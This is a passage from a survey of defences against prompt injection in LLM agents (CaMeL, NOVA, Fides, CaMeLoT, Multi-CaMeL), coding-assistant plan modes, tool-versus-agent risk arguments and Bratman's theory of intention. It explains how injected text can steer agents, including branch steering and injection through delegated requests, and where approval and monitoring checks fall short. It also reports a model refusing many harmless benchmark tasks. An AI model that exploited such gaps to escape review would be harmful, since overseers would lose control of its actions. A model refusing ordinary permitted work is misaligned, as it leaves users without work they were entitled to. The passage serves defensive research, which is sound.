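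The tags can be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents by Garby, Gordon and Sands, identifies a gap in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks information. Suppose a program sets `answer` to "free" and changes it to "busy" only if the calendar contains an event. If there is no event, the interpreter skips the change and `answer` keeps its trusted tag, although its value now reveals that the calendar is empty. Better tracking could close this gap, so the fault is more in the implementation than in the idea of planning first.

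### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many harmless tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL on two benchmarks. AssetOpsBench has questions about industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo has office tasks involving things such as email, banking and travel. In both, a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents, and in the CaMeL runs each agent had its own copy of the system. The researchers switched off the permission rules, so refused actions don't account for any of the drop in completed tasks.

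| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Most of the failures came from fixing the plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a result showed that the task needed another step, and the program had no branch for it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for a nearby period, and the program continued with the wrong data. A ReAct agent reads each result, so it could catch these problems. CaMeL's planner also has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers had to add descriptions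 of what each tool returns.

Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that more capable models lose less performance. GPT-5.5's results support this, but Fable 5 lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench, more than the older GPT-4.1 did. Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo results are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. On the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

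The measured benefit also varied by model. Without CaMeL, prompt injections succeeded in 36.1% of GPT-4.1's test cases, 1.5% of Fable 5's and none of GPT-5.5's. With CaMeL on each agent, the rate was at most 0.5% for every model. For GPT-5.5, CaMeL therefore lowered task completion on MultiAgentDojo by 13 percentage points without preventing any attacks in the benchmark. CaMeL may still be worth using with such a model, because its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought to test. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model included.

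### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

The tools in these benchmarks have clear names and predictable outputs. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has only general actions, such as clicking at a certain position. The same click could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action, which CaMeL's planner is not allowed to do.

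Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) took on this problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their method, NOVA, has the planner write a program that repeats three operations:

1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the current screen.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model checks the description against a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible".
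3. **Act.** The interpreter takes the matching branch and clicks or types. The vision model supplies the coordinates.

To find this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the program first has to check whether a browser is open and whether it already shows a weather site. It then has to handle any cookie banner, look for a search box under several descriptions, and check after each click that the screen has changed. The researchers put common routines like these into the planner's instructions so that the planner can focus on what is specific to the task.

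| Average per plan | AgentDojo (office tools) | Computer use, basic instructions | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in a NOVA plan are fallbacks that a given run doesn't use. Forty branches could create about a trillion different paths, but the program doesn't need to list each one because its branches can rejoin. For example, the agent looks for the same search box whether or not it had to close a cookie banner first.

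Foerster and colleagues tested NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They first ran three computer-use agents without protection, with a limit of 15 steps. They then repeated the tasks each agent had solved, using that agent's model as the quarantined vision model.

| Vision model | Tasks solved without protection | Solved with NOVA in one attempt | Solved at least once in five attempts |
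|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 57% of a frontier model's performance retained is Claude's result with five attempts, and it applies only if something can pick out the successful plan. For a user whose agent gets one try, 28% is more realistic. But this comparison is somewhat unfair to NOVA because the researchers chose tasks that the unprotected agent had happened to solve, and that agent might fail some of them on a second run.

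The other headline figure, an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, also depends on extra attempts. UI-TARS alone solved 60 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. With NOVA, it solved 51 in one attempt and 77 in three. NOVA also adds a large model as the planner, so even a gain with equal attempts wouldn't show that planning in advance helps by itself.

The results show that a planner can work from the request alone on many tasks that seem impossible to plan this way. The instructions to observe and verify made a large difference. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, a planner with only basic instructions succeeded on 6.7% in one attempt, compared with 41.7% for NOVA. The choice of vision model hardly affected the success rate with five attempts on those tasks, which ranged from 65.0% to 68.3%, so success seems to depend mainly on how well the planner anticipates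 what will happen.

These branches weaken the protection. In AgentDojo plans, 79% of branches depend only on values inside the program, such as a loop counter, whereas 91% of branches in NOVA plans depend on what happens while the program runs. If something on a web page misleads the vision model, the agent may take a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation, such as clicking an advertisement as if it were a cookie banner. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Permission rules don't help much, because a rule about clicking can't distinguish a safe click from a dangerous one. The researchers tried checking the vision model's answers against a second model and against the page's underlying code, but neither check reliably prevented branch steering.

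### Writing one line of the plan at a time

Fides, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gets similar protection without a complete plan. Its planner chooses one tool call per turn, much like a ReAct agent. When a tool returns untrusted data, the system stores the data under a name such as `x1` and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass `x1` to another tool without reading the data.

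An agent can therefore decide step by step and still be safe from redirection, as long as untrusted text never reaches the part that makes the decisions. Planning in advance is one way to ensure this, because the planner finishes before the agent reads any outside data.

Fides also has an advantage over a complete plan because its planner can read trusted results and adapt to them. It hides only data that would restrict what the agent may do next. When the planner needs to know something about hidden data, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for instructions in that data to reach the planner.

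Fides stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when its permission rules were on. When both used the same kind of enforcement, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic step-by-step planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% relative to the basic planner.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides to computer use. They let the planner see yes-or-no answers but limited how often it could query the same hidden value, because enough answers would reveal the contents. This version solved 33.3% of the 60 UI-TARS tasks in one attempt and 66.7% in five, close to the results for complete plans. Because it sent the planner the full history at every step, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for complete plans.

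### Checking the plan before it runs

A program can also check a complete plan before the agent does anything. CaMeL's permission rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express requirements about the order of steps or what must happen later. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, handles such requirements by turning the plan into a diagram of possible states and using a standard verification tool to test every path through it.

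Their main example is an agent that responds to security alerts at a company. One rule requires the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network:

**Always (the agent disconnects a computer ⇒ it has already requested approval).**

If a path breaks the rule, the tool returns that path as a counterexample, and the planner uses it to repair the program. This replanning happens before the agent has read any outside data, so the guarantee still holds.

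CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote to test it, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result is a demonstration rather than a fair comparison. CaMeLoT's checker must also assume that any condition could turn out either way and treat values of unknown origin as untrusted, so it can reject a safe plan.

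Permission rules can block an agent's plan even when there is no attack. The researchers ran 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked the plan in 17 cases, and in another 22 the plan failed under both systems because it didn't do what the user wanted. A better planner could reduce those 22 failures, but the 17 blocked plans may require different rules.

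### Agents that give each other instructions

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent delegates work to another. For example, a coordinating agent might insert text from a database into a request to an email agent. The email agent's planner treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so it may add steps because of the database text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool is vulnerable to this problem, even if each agent is secure on its own.

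Multi-CaMeL splits each request into a message containing instructions and a separate list of variables containing data. The interpreter rejects the message if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's program can use the data, but its planner can't see it. The receiving agent still writes its plan only when it gets the request, so nobody writes the whole system's plan at the start. However, every part of that plan comes from trusted text.

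Multi-CaMeL stopped all the attacks in MultiAgentDojo. The researchers describe the extra loss in task success as modest, which fits AssetOpsBench, where success fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The loss was larger in MultiAgentDojo, where average success fell by about 9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 42.3% to 26.8%.

### Which tasks allow full separation

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data contain. If *S*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are *d*, the sets for all possible *d* must have at least one sequence in common:

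**⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*.**

Sending a fixed reminder to a known address meets this condition, but the calendar request doesn't, because it needs a new entry if the user is free and a message if the user is busy. CaMeL can still handle the request because its program includes the steps for both cases. Full separation therefore works for a wider range of tasks, those where the planner can list in advance every kind of step that might be needed.

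Many office tasks belong to this class. Some computer-use tasks do too, but this often depends on how well the planner knows the program or website. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to find a list of natural products on drugs.com. The links in the site's search results don't mention the list, and the agent has to go through a general page about medications and then a list of categories. A planner that knew the site could write this route in advance, but one that didn't would have to guess.

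Better knowledge doesn't help when the data contain the instructions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The agent can't choose its steps without reading the list. If only the user can edit the list, the system can treat it as trusted and let the planner read it. But if coworkers can add items, their text has to influence what the agent does. The planner can limit that influence by preparing a branch for each familiar kind of item, such as booking a room or sending a reminder, and leaving everything else to the user.

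## Coding assistants that ask for approval of a plan before acting

CaMeL's planner has to finish before the agent reads any outside data. Coding assistants usually read before they plan, because it is hard to plan a change to a program without knowing what is in it. In *plan mode*, the assistant reads the code, writes a plan and waits for a person to approve it before editing anything. Text in a file or a bug report can therefore influence the plan, and the reviewer has to notice if it has.

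When the user switches on plan mode, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI ask for approval of a plan before acting. Google replaced Gemini CLI with a newer program for unpaid users in June 2026 but still documents Gemini CLI.

### From a request to an approved plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic, the user can then ask for changes, approve the plan but confirm each edit, or approve it and let the assistant work in *auto mode*, where a second model reviews its actions. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

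Gemini CLI adds a stage before the formal plan. According to Google's *Plan Mode*, the assistant first discusses its findings and waits for the user to agree on an approach. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) presents the assistant's tool for asking the user questions as an alternative to guessing what the user meant.

A lesson for engineering teams, Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, includes a sample plan for a web page that shows customers the status of their claims. In shortened form:

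```
Files that change:  StatusPanel.tsx (new), status.py, test_status.py
Order of work:      1. Add a service that returns a claim's status
                    2. Build the panel that displays it
                    3. Add the panel to the site's navigation
Risk:               The claims system limits requests to 50 a second,
                    so the panel must store recent answers
Proof:              Tests cover the four claim states;
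                    the page matches the approved design
```

The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's implementation and reports that such a plan is an ordinary text file in a folder that belongs to Claude (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025). When the model has finished planning, it calls a tool that ends plan mode, but it doesn't pass the plan to this tool. Claude Code instead reads the file from disk and shows it to the user, and the model then works from it.

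The model can normally still see the planning conversation while it implements the plan. An optional setting lets the user clear that conversation on approval, in which case the plan has to contain everything the implementation needs. Even when the conversation is kept, the lesson recommends revising the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could implement it. In Gemini CLI with automatic model selection, a stronger "Pro" model writes the plan and a faster "Flash" model does the editing.

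### What the program enforces

The program enforces some of these rules as permissions, regardless of the model's output, but others are only instructions, which the model may fail to follow.

| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Editing before approval | The program blocks it, except in terminal sessions where the user has made a no-permissions mode available | The program blocks it, except for text files in the plans folder |
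| Running commands while planning | Depends on the settings: no review, review by a second model, or a prompt to the user for anything outside a read-only set | Not on the list of allowed tools, but users can add rules that permit it |
| Agreeing on an approach before finishing the plan | Instruction to ask about open questions (as of December 2025) | Instruction |
| Keeping to the plan after approval | No check described | No check described |

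Ronacher found less enforcement in Claude Code than the table shows. In December 2025, the tools for writing files were still available in plan mode, and the model used one to edit its plan. As far as he could tell, only repeated reminders in the prompt kept it from editing anything else. Anthropic may have added the block since then. The program may also have already refused such edits when the model attempted them, which would be easy to miss if the tools were still listed. Or he may have been seeing the exception, since he habitually runs Claude Code with all permissions granted.

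Gemini CLI's restrictions come from a built-in policy file, and users can add their own rules. A rule that doesn't name any modes also applies in plan mode, so a user who permits a command for ordinary work can accidentally permit it during planning. When Gemini CLI runs from a script with nobody present, it approves the plan automatically and switches to a setting that carries out every action without asking. In that case, plan mode only makes the assistant write a plan first.

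### What happens to the plan after approval

Approval mainly changes what the assistant may do. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, involve unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text. It checks actions against the request rather than the plan. In Gemini CLI, according to Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*, the program marks the plan as approved and switches to the editing mode that the user chose. Neither company describes comparing later edits with the plan. An approved plan is therefore much like the written plans that agents often departed from in the ReAct loop, with nothing like CaMeL's interpreter to make the assistant follow it.

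A team can add its own check on whether the assistant followed the plan. In the workflow that Anthropic teaches, the engineer saves the approved plan alongside the code, and a later review compares the finished change with it. If the work departs from the plan, someone updates the plan at the same time, and a script can enforce this. The project's history then records the departures, but the assistant can still make them. A final match between plan and code is weak evidence that the plan guided the work, because the plan may have been changed to fit the code.

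Strict enforcement would also cause problems. The third step of the sample plan adds the panel to the site's navigation, but the list of files doesn't seem to include a navigation file. A program that allowed edits only to the listed files would probably stop the assistant from completing a step the engineer had approved.

### What a reviewer can tell from reading a plan

If nothing requires the assistant to follow the plan, the value of approval depends largely on what a person can learn by reading it. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can recognise helpful plans. In the study, 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions using plans written by language models, with two plans for each question. Participants chose the plan they expected to be more useful, then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, with a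 calculator or web search and a three-minute limit. From 4,388 of these attempts, the researchers scored each plan on how accurately and quickly people answered with it, adjusting for their skill.

They also gave the plans to a ReAct agent built on GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o and six *reward models* choose between the plans. Reward models score a language model's answers, and most learn to do so from people's preferences. The table shows how often each choice matched the plan that worked better. Guessing would match it 50% of the time.

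| Who or what chose | Better for people, maths | Better for people, trivia | Better for the agent, maths | Better for the agent, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% |

With about 150 questions of each kind, none of the figures for people is clearly different from guessing. The last two columns are closest to plan mode, where a person judges the plan and a model carries it out. The reward models did worse than guessing in those columns, so training a model to write plans that they score highly could produce plans that agents do worse with. People did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so they weren't simply choosing plans that suited them.

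People tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Simple features like these explained 12% to 14% of the variation in what people preferred, but no more than about 5% of the variation in what helped them. Short plans did help with trivia, so the preference wasn't always a mistake. But the prompt Ronacher found in Claude Code calls for a plan "concise enough to scan quickly", and users may approve such a plan more easily even if it is no better.

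Some flaws only appear when someone tries the plan. For one question, participants had to find which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. The plan people preferred used a single search, which returned an irrelevant page when one participant tried it. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. A reader couldn't have known how the search tool would respond, just as an engineer may not know that a library behaves differently from its documentation. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. Most failures came from carrying out a valid step badly, which no review of the plan could have prevented.

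These results don't show that approving a coding plan is worthless. None of the tasks involved code, and people were usually choosing between two usable plans because the researchers had checked them for quality. An engineer who knows what a request was for can notice that a plan changes the wrong database or is based on a misunderstanding of the request. Approval is probably more useful for checking whether the assistant has understood the task than for predicting whether the plan will work. To test this directly, researchers could ask engineers to accept or reject plans, let the assistant carry out all of them in copies of the project, and compare the results of the accepted and rejected plans.

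### Tools that advise without acting

Writers on AI risk were arguing about whether to separate planning from acting long before coding assistants had a plan mode. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He described two kinds of program that begin with the same calculation:

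- A **tool** calculates which action would maximise some quantity, then reports that action, its likely effects and other options that score well.
- An **agent** calculates the action in the same way, then carries it out.

When programmers can separate a program's calculation from the action that follows, they can make the program report the result instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky argued that such a tool might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it isn't instructed to maximise anything through its report.

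A planner has to gather information, which already involves acting. Karnofsky's answer to this objection was that a tool could use a fixed set of safe actions to collect data and recommend any others. People could then stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Plan mode follows this design fairly closely until the user approves the plan, with reading and searching as the safe actions.

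Karnofsky's tool shows the user the alternatives, whereas the prompt that Ronacher found tells the model to include only the approach it recommends. Anthropic's lesson partly makes up for this by telling engineers to ask Claude which options it rejected. Karnofsky's argument about deception is also weaker for a language model, because training may reward the report itself. A model trained on people's preferences could write plans that are more persuasive than useful, even if it doesn't intend to mislead.

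### Why people might stop checking

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents would outperform tools. One advantage is economic, because a person who has to approve each decision limits the speed of the whole system. Suppose an assistant needs 20 minutes for a task and its user needs 10 to review the plan. A faster assistant could cut the total from 30 minutes to no less than 10, which is at most a threefold speedup. Gwern also expected review to get worse over time, because people who come to trust a system check it less carefully and lose the skill to correct it.

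Plan mode reduces this burden by replacing many small approvals with one larger one, but both products let users skip even that approval. Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal now start in auto mode by default, and Gemini CLI approves its own plans when it runs from a script. These choices fit Gwern's prediction about economic pressure, but they don't show that assistants do better work without supervision.

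Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to examine, run experiments and learn from the results. An agent can always refrain from acting, so in principle it can do everything a tool can do and more. This assumes that the agent has learned when to refrain, which a cautious user may doubt. Plan mode keeps part of the advantage, since the assistant still chooses which files to read and which questions to ask. But the assistant loses the information that comes only from changing something, such as whether a trial patch makes the tests pass. It could recover much of this by experimenting on a disposable copy of the project before writing its plan.

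### Plans that are dangerous whoever carries them out

The 2022 post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that taking away a model's ability to act removes less of the danger than it seems to. In its story, a user asks a language model with no memory or goals of its own for a better way to get many paperclips by tomorrow. The model replies with a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs that code. The user reads the script and decides not to run it. In this scenario, running the script could have let it grow into a powerful system that nobody intended to build.

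According to the post, the danger comes from a model being extremely good at finding ways to reach a goal, because some of the most effective ways are harmful. A simple script, or a person following the model's advice, can carry out the plan. In one of its examples, the model only advises people who are building a paperclip factory, and its advice leads them to invent self-replicating machines. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a tool can find may be one that uses the AI itself to carry it out, as every plan in plan mode already does.

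The argument applies to ordinary coding plans too. If a plan deletes a table that another program needs, the damage is the same whether the assistant or the engineer runs the command. Approval prevents the damage only if the reviewer notices the problem. The post acknowledges that it is easier to hold back when no agent is carrying out the plan, and its user avoids the harm by reading the script first. That was possible partly because the script was short and it was clear from the text that it would run code nobody had seen. Approving a step such as "fix any failing tests" also means approving code that doesn't exist yet, but this is much easier to overlook.

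A reader of the post objected that an agent has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while writing it, so picturing all the planning as happening first is misleading. The post's author replied that the model in the story also chooses its steps as they are needed, and that being good at choosing the next step is still different from being the one that carries it out.

The distinction holds in principle, but the objection shows a real limit of plan mode. The sample plan requires the panel to store recent answers but doesn't specify for how long. If the panel keeps them too briefly, it may exceed the limit of 50 requests a second, and if it keeps them too long, customers will see claims as pending after the company has settled them. The assistant chooses the storage time after the engineer has approved the plan, and that choice may go unchecked unless the engineer also reviews the edits.

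## Bratman's theory of intention and the agents built on it

The engineer in the last example approved a plan that left open how long the panel should store its answers. The philosopher Michael Bratman regards such gaps as a normal and useful part of planning. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that people with limited time and knowledge benefit from deciding part of what they will do in advance, working out the rest later, and keeping to their decisions unless they have a reason to reconsider. Computer scientists used his theory to design *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, programs that store their intentions separately from their beliefs and desires.

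### Plans with gaps in them

In Bratman's theory, an intention is a commitment to act, and intentions combine into larger plans. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses "plan" only for something an agent has adopted, not for a recipe it knows. Someone may know how to bake bread without planning to bake any.

An agent can adopt a plan that leaves parts of the day unscheduled or sets a goal without specifying how to reach it. For example, it may decide to buy a book on the way home without choosing a route or a way to pay. Working out such details far in advance is often wasted effort, because the world may change before they matter.

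Bratman's theory makes three demands on plans:

- **Consistency.** An agent should be able to carry out all its plans together if its beliefs are true. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash. It doesn't conflict with a plan simply to buy the book, because a card would also do.
- **Means-end coherence.** The agent has to fill in the means in time. It can choose how to pay when it reaches the till, but it needs a route before it sets off.
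- **Stability.** The agent should resist reopening what it has settled. This is weaker than *resolute choice*, in which an agent keeps to a plan even when it would now prefer another.

Limited time is one reason to have such plans. The world can change while an agent deliberates, in ways that undermine the deliberation. An earlier decision, such as to attend a meeting, reduces the work by giving the agent a definite question (how to get there) and ruling out options that would make it miss the meeting. An agent with four decisions to make and six options for each would have to consider 1,296 combinations to compare them all. If it settles the decisions in turn, it considers at most 24 options, though it may miss the best combination.

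Bratman also argues that people need stable intentions to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. If Ana intends to be at a meeting, she can book a taxi for afterwards and a colleague can prepare her papers. Neither would make much sense if she might change her mind every hour. But an agent that recomputed its choice every hour would keep reaching the same answer if nothing relevant changed, and would be just as easy to rely on. So the need to coordinate supports stability mainly where new information keeps arriving.

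### A filter with an override

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent, later called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). It works roughly as follows:

1. One component proposes ways to fill the gaps in the agent's existing plans. Another proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
2. A *compatibility filter* compares each option with the existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
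3. A *filter override* checks the same options for a few important features, such as a large saving. If an incompatible option has one, the agent reconsiders the intention that the option conflicts with.
4. Deliberation weighs the remaining options and adds its choice to the agent's plans. It can also decide to keep the old intention.

The filter saves computation only if it takes much less than deliberation does. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time, which a computer can do quickly. A crude filter will sometimes let an incompatible option through or block a compatible one.

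Some philosophers object that an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani (2024) replies in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that this matters little for designing an agent, because intentions can have their own function in the program whatever they consist of.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The first of Rosie's several jobs is to fix a broken display. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burned out, plans to replace it, and brings a new one. The table shows six things that could happen next.

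| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result of deliberating | Was it right to reconsider or not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turn up the contrast instead | Yes, this is much cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair it, which is slightly better | No, deliberating cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Yes | Replace it as planned | No, nothing changed |
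| There is a spare tube, worse than Rosie's | No | Would have kept the plan | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and Rosie has time | No | Would have switched | No, it missed an easy gain |
| There is a slightly better spare, and Rosie is busy | No | Would have switched | Yes, deliberating would have displaced important work |

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders and *bold* when it doesn't. In the last row, Rosie installs the worse tube. They argue that this isn't a flaw in Rosie's design, because the drawbacks of switching would have outweighed the benefits.

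No override can get every case right. An override that triggered reconsideration only when it would lead to a worthwhile change would need the result of deliberation in advance, and then the agent could switch without deliberating. Designers therefore have to choose which mistakes to risk. Rosie should reconsider whenever a cheaper repair seems possible if tubes are expensive, but should ignore spares if tubes are all much alike. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might also adjust its override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

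### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette tested the design in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear while it works, so it has to decide whether to keep going towards the hole it has chosen. In their version of the override, the agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than the current one by some margin *v*. According to Cariani, the more sophisticated of their two methods of deliberation compares holes by this formula:

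**likely value = points ÷ (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs).**

Suppose *v* is 2 and the agent is heading for a 6-point hole four steps away. The hole needs two tiles, which lie one and two steps from it, so its likely value is 6 ÷ (4 + 2 × 3) = 0.6. Now a 9-point hole appears six steps away, with its tiles five and seven steps from it. The agent deliberates because the new hole is worth 3 points more, but the hole's likely value is only 9 ÷ (6 + 2 × 12) = 0.3, so the agent has wasted its time. If a 7-point hole appears instead, one step away and with each of its two tiles one step from it, its likely value is 7 ÷ (1 + 2 × 2) = 1.4. The agent ignores it because it is worth only 1 point more.

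In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version of the game and varied how often the agent reconsidered. Their cautious agent deliberated again at every clock tick, their bold agent did so only after completing its current intention, and others did so after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

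The time needed for planning also matters. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and each step and each deliberation takes one tick. A bold agent deliberates once and arrives after 11 ticks, while a cautious agent deliberates before every step and arrives after 20. If holes stay open for hundreds of ticks, the bold agent can fill nearly twice as many. If they usually close after five, it will often walk to a hole that no longer exists. If each deliberation took ten ticks, the cautious agent would need 110 ticks for the trip and the bold one 20, so the cautious agent would do better only if it avoided a great many wasted trips. If deliberation took no time, the cautious agent would lose nothing by reconsidering, unless its new choices were sometimes worse than its old ones, as they seem to have been for the language agents in Crafter.

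### Cariani's rule for reconsidering

Cariani wants a rule for reconsidering intentions that works for any task and takes almost no computation. He argues that earlier rules fail to meet one of these requirements. Pollack and Ringuette's rule takes little computation but depends on the scoring in Tileworld, so it would work badly even in a variant where the agent had to reach a target score as quickly as possible. Reconsidering at fixed intervals works in any task, but Cariani thinks an agent should respond to changes rather than to the passage of time.

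A more general rule would compare how desirable the new option and the current plan are overall, but that would take nearly as much effort as deliberating.

Cariani also criticises a proposal by Schut and colleagues, who treat reconsideration as reasoning about whether to reason. In one version, the agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than its distance from its chosen hole, it carries on. For example, if the average distance is 6 and the chosen hole is 5 steps away, the agent carries on after one new hole (6/1 = 6) but reconsiders after three (6/3 = 2). Cariani objects that this rule doesn't account for how valuable or how close the new holes are. He also argues that comparing two features of the board hardly counts as reasoning about reasoning, though this is more an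 objection to the label than to the method.

His own rule uses *known determinants*, the factors that make an option desirable and that the agent can check for free or nearly so. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such factor *i*,

**value of the alternative on *i* − value of the current plan on *i* > threshold for *i*.**

In Tileworld the factors might be points and distance. If the agent also reconsiders for any hole at least three steps closer than its current one, it will notice the 7-point hole in the example above. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is a special case in which points are the only factor.

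The agent compares an option only with its current answer to the same question. Suppose it has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and then a favourite singer announces a concert in Washington on the same evening. The concert and the musical are competing answers to the question of where to spend the evening. If the agent had no plans for that evening, the override would not be needed, because the agent would consider the concert when it planned the evening.

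The quick check can make the agent reconsider needlessly. Suppose the concert ticket costs 110 dollars less than the musical ticket and the threshold for price is 80 dollars. The agent reconsiders, finds that it can't get a refund on its tickets or hotel, and keeps its plan. It has lost only the time it spent deliberating. But such false alarms become more common with every factor the agent checks. If each of ten factors gives a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will do so about 40% of the time.

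A missed opportunity can be more serious. Suppose an agent rates options on price, travel time and enjoyment, with a threshold of 20 points for each, and an option's overall value is the sum of its ratings. An alternative that is 15 points better on all three is 45 points better overall, but the agent never considers it. The agent does reconsider for an alternative that is 25 points better on price and 60 points worse on enjoyment. It could fix this by treating the sum of the ratings as a fourth factor, which Cariani's rule seems to allow. This works only if the agent can already measure price, time and enjoyment on one scale, and much of the effort in real deliberation goes into finding that scale.

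The rule also can't distinguish the last two rows of Rosie's table. The spare tube is equally good in both, and the rows differ only in how busy Rosie is. Cariani mentions that thresholds could vary with the circumstances but doesn't develop the idea. His case for the rule is conceptual, and he calls for simulations to compare it with its rivals.

### Putting a price on stability

Cariani's rule leaves out how a change of plan affects other people, which matters under Bratman's argument from coordination. One way to include this effect is Tewari's model, which applies a penalty for every action that a revision changes. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the paper's themes. The results used here follow mathematically from the model's assumptions, and Tewari fitted none of the numbers to data.

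In the model, an agent whose plan has broken can repair it or write a new one. Deeper damage takes more work to repair and leaves a worse plan, so the agent should repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage. The damage includes every later action that depended on the broken one. If each step in a 12-step plan depends on the one before, breaking a random step affects 6.5 steps on average, counting the broken one. The average is 2.5 with three independent chains of four steps, and 1 with 12 independent steps. Bratman's partial plans should also limit the damage, since a step the agent hasn't chosen yet can't break.

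Suppose a repaired plan would be worth 6 less than a new one. The repair takes 1 unit of effort and changes 2 actions, while replanning takes 3 units and changes 12. The agent should keep the repaired plan if each changed action costs other people at least

**(6 + 1 − 3) ÷ (12 − 2) = 0.4.**

Replacing the plan could easily cause more disruption than that if colleagues have already arranged their work around it. If nobody has seen the plan, replacing it may cause almost none, and the agent should write the better one.

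### Choosing ends and means together

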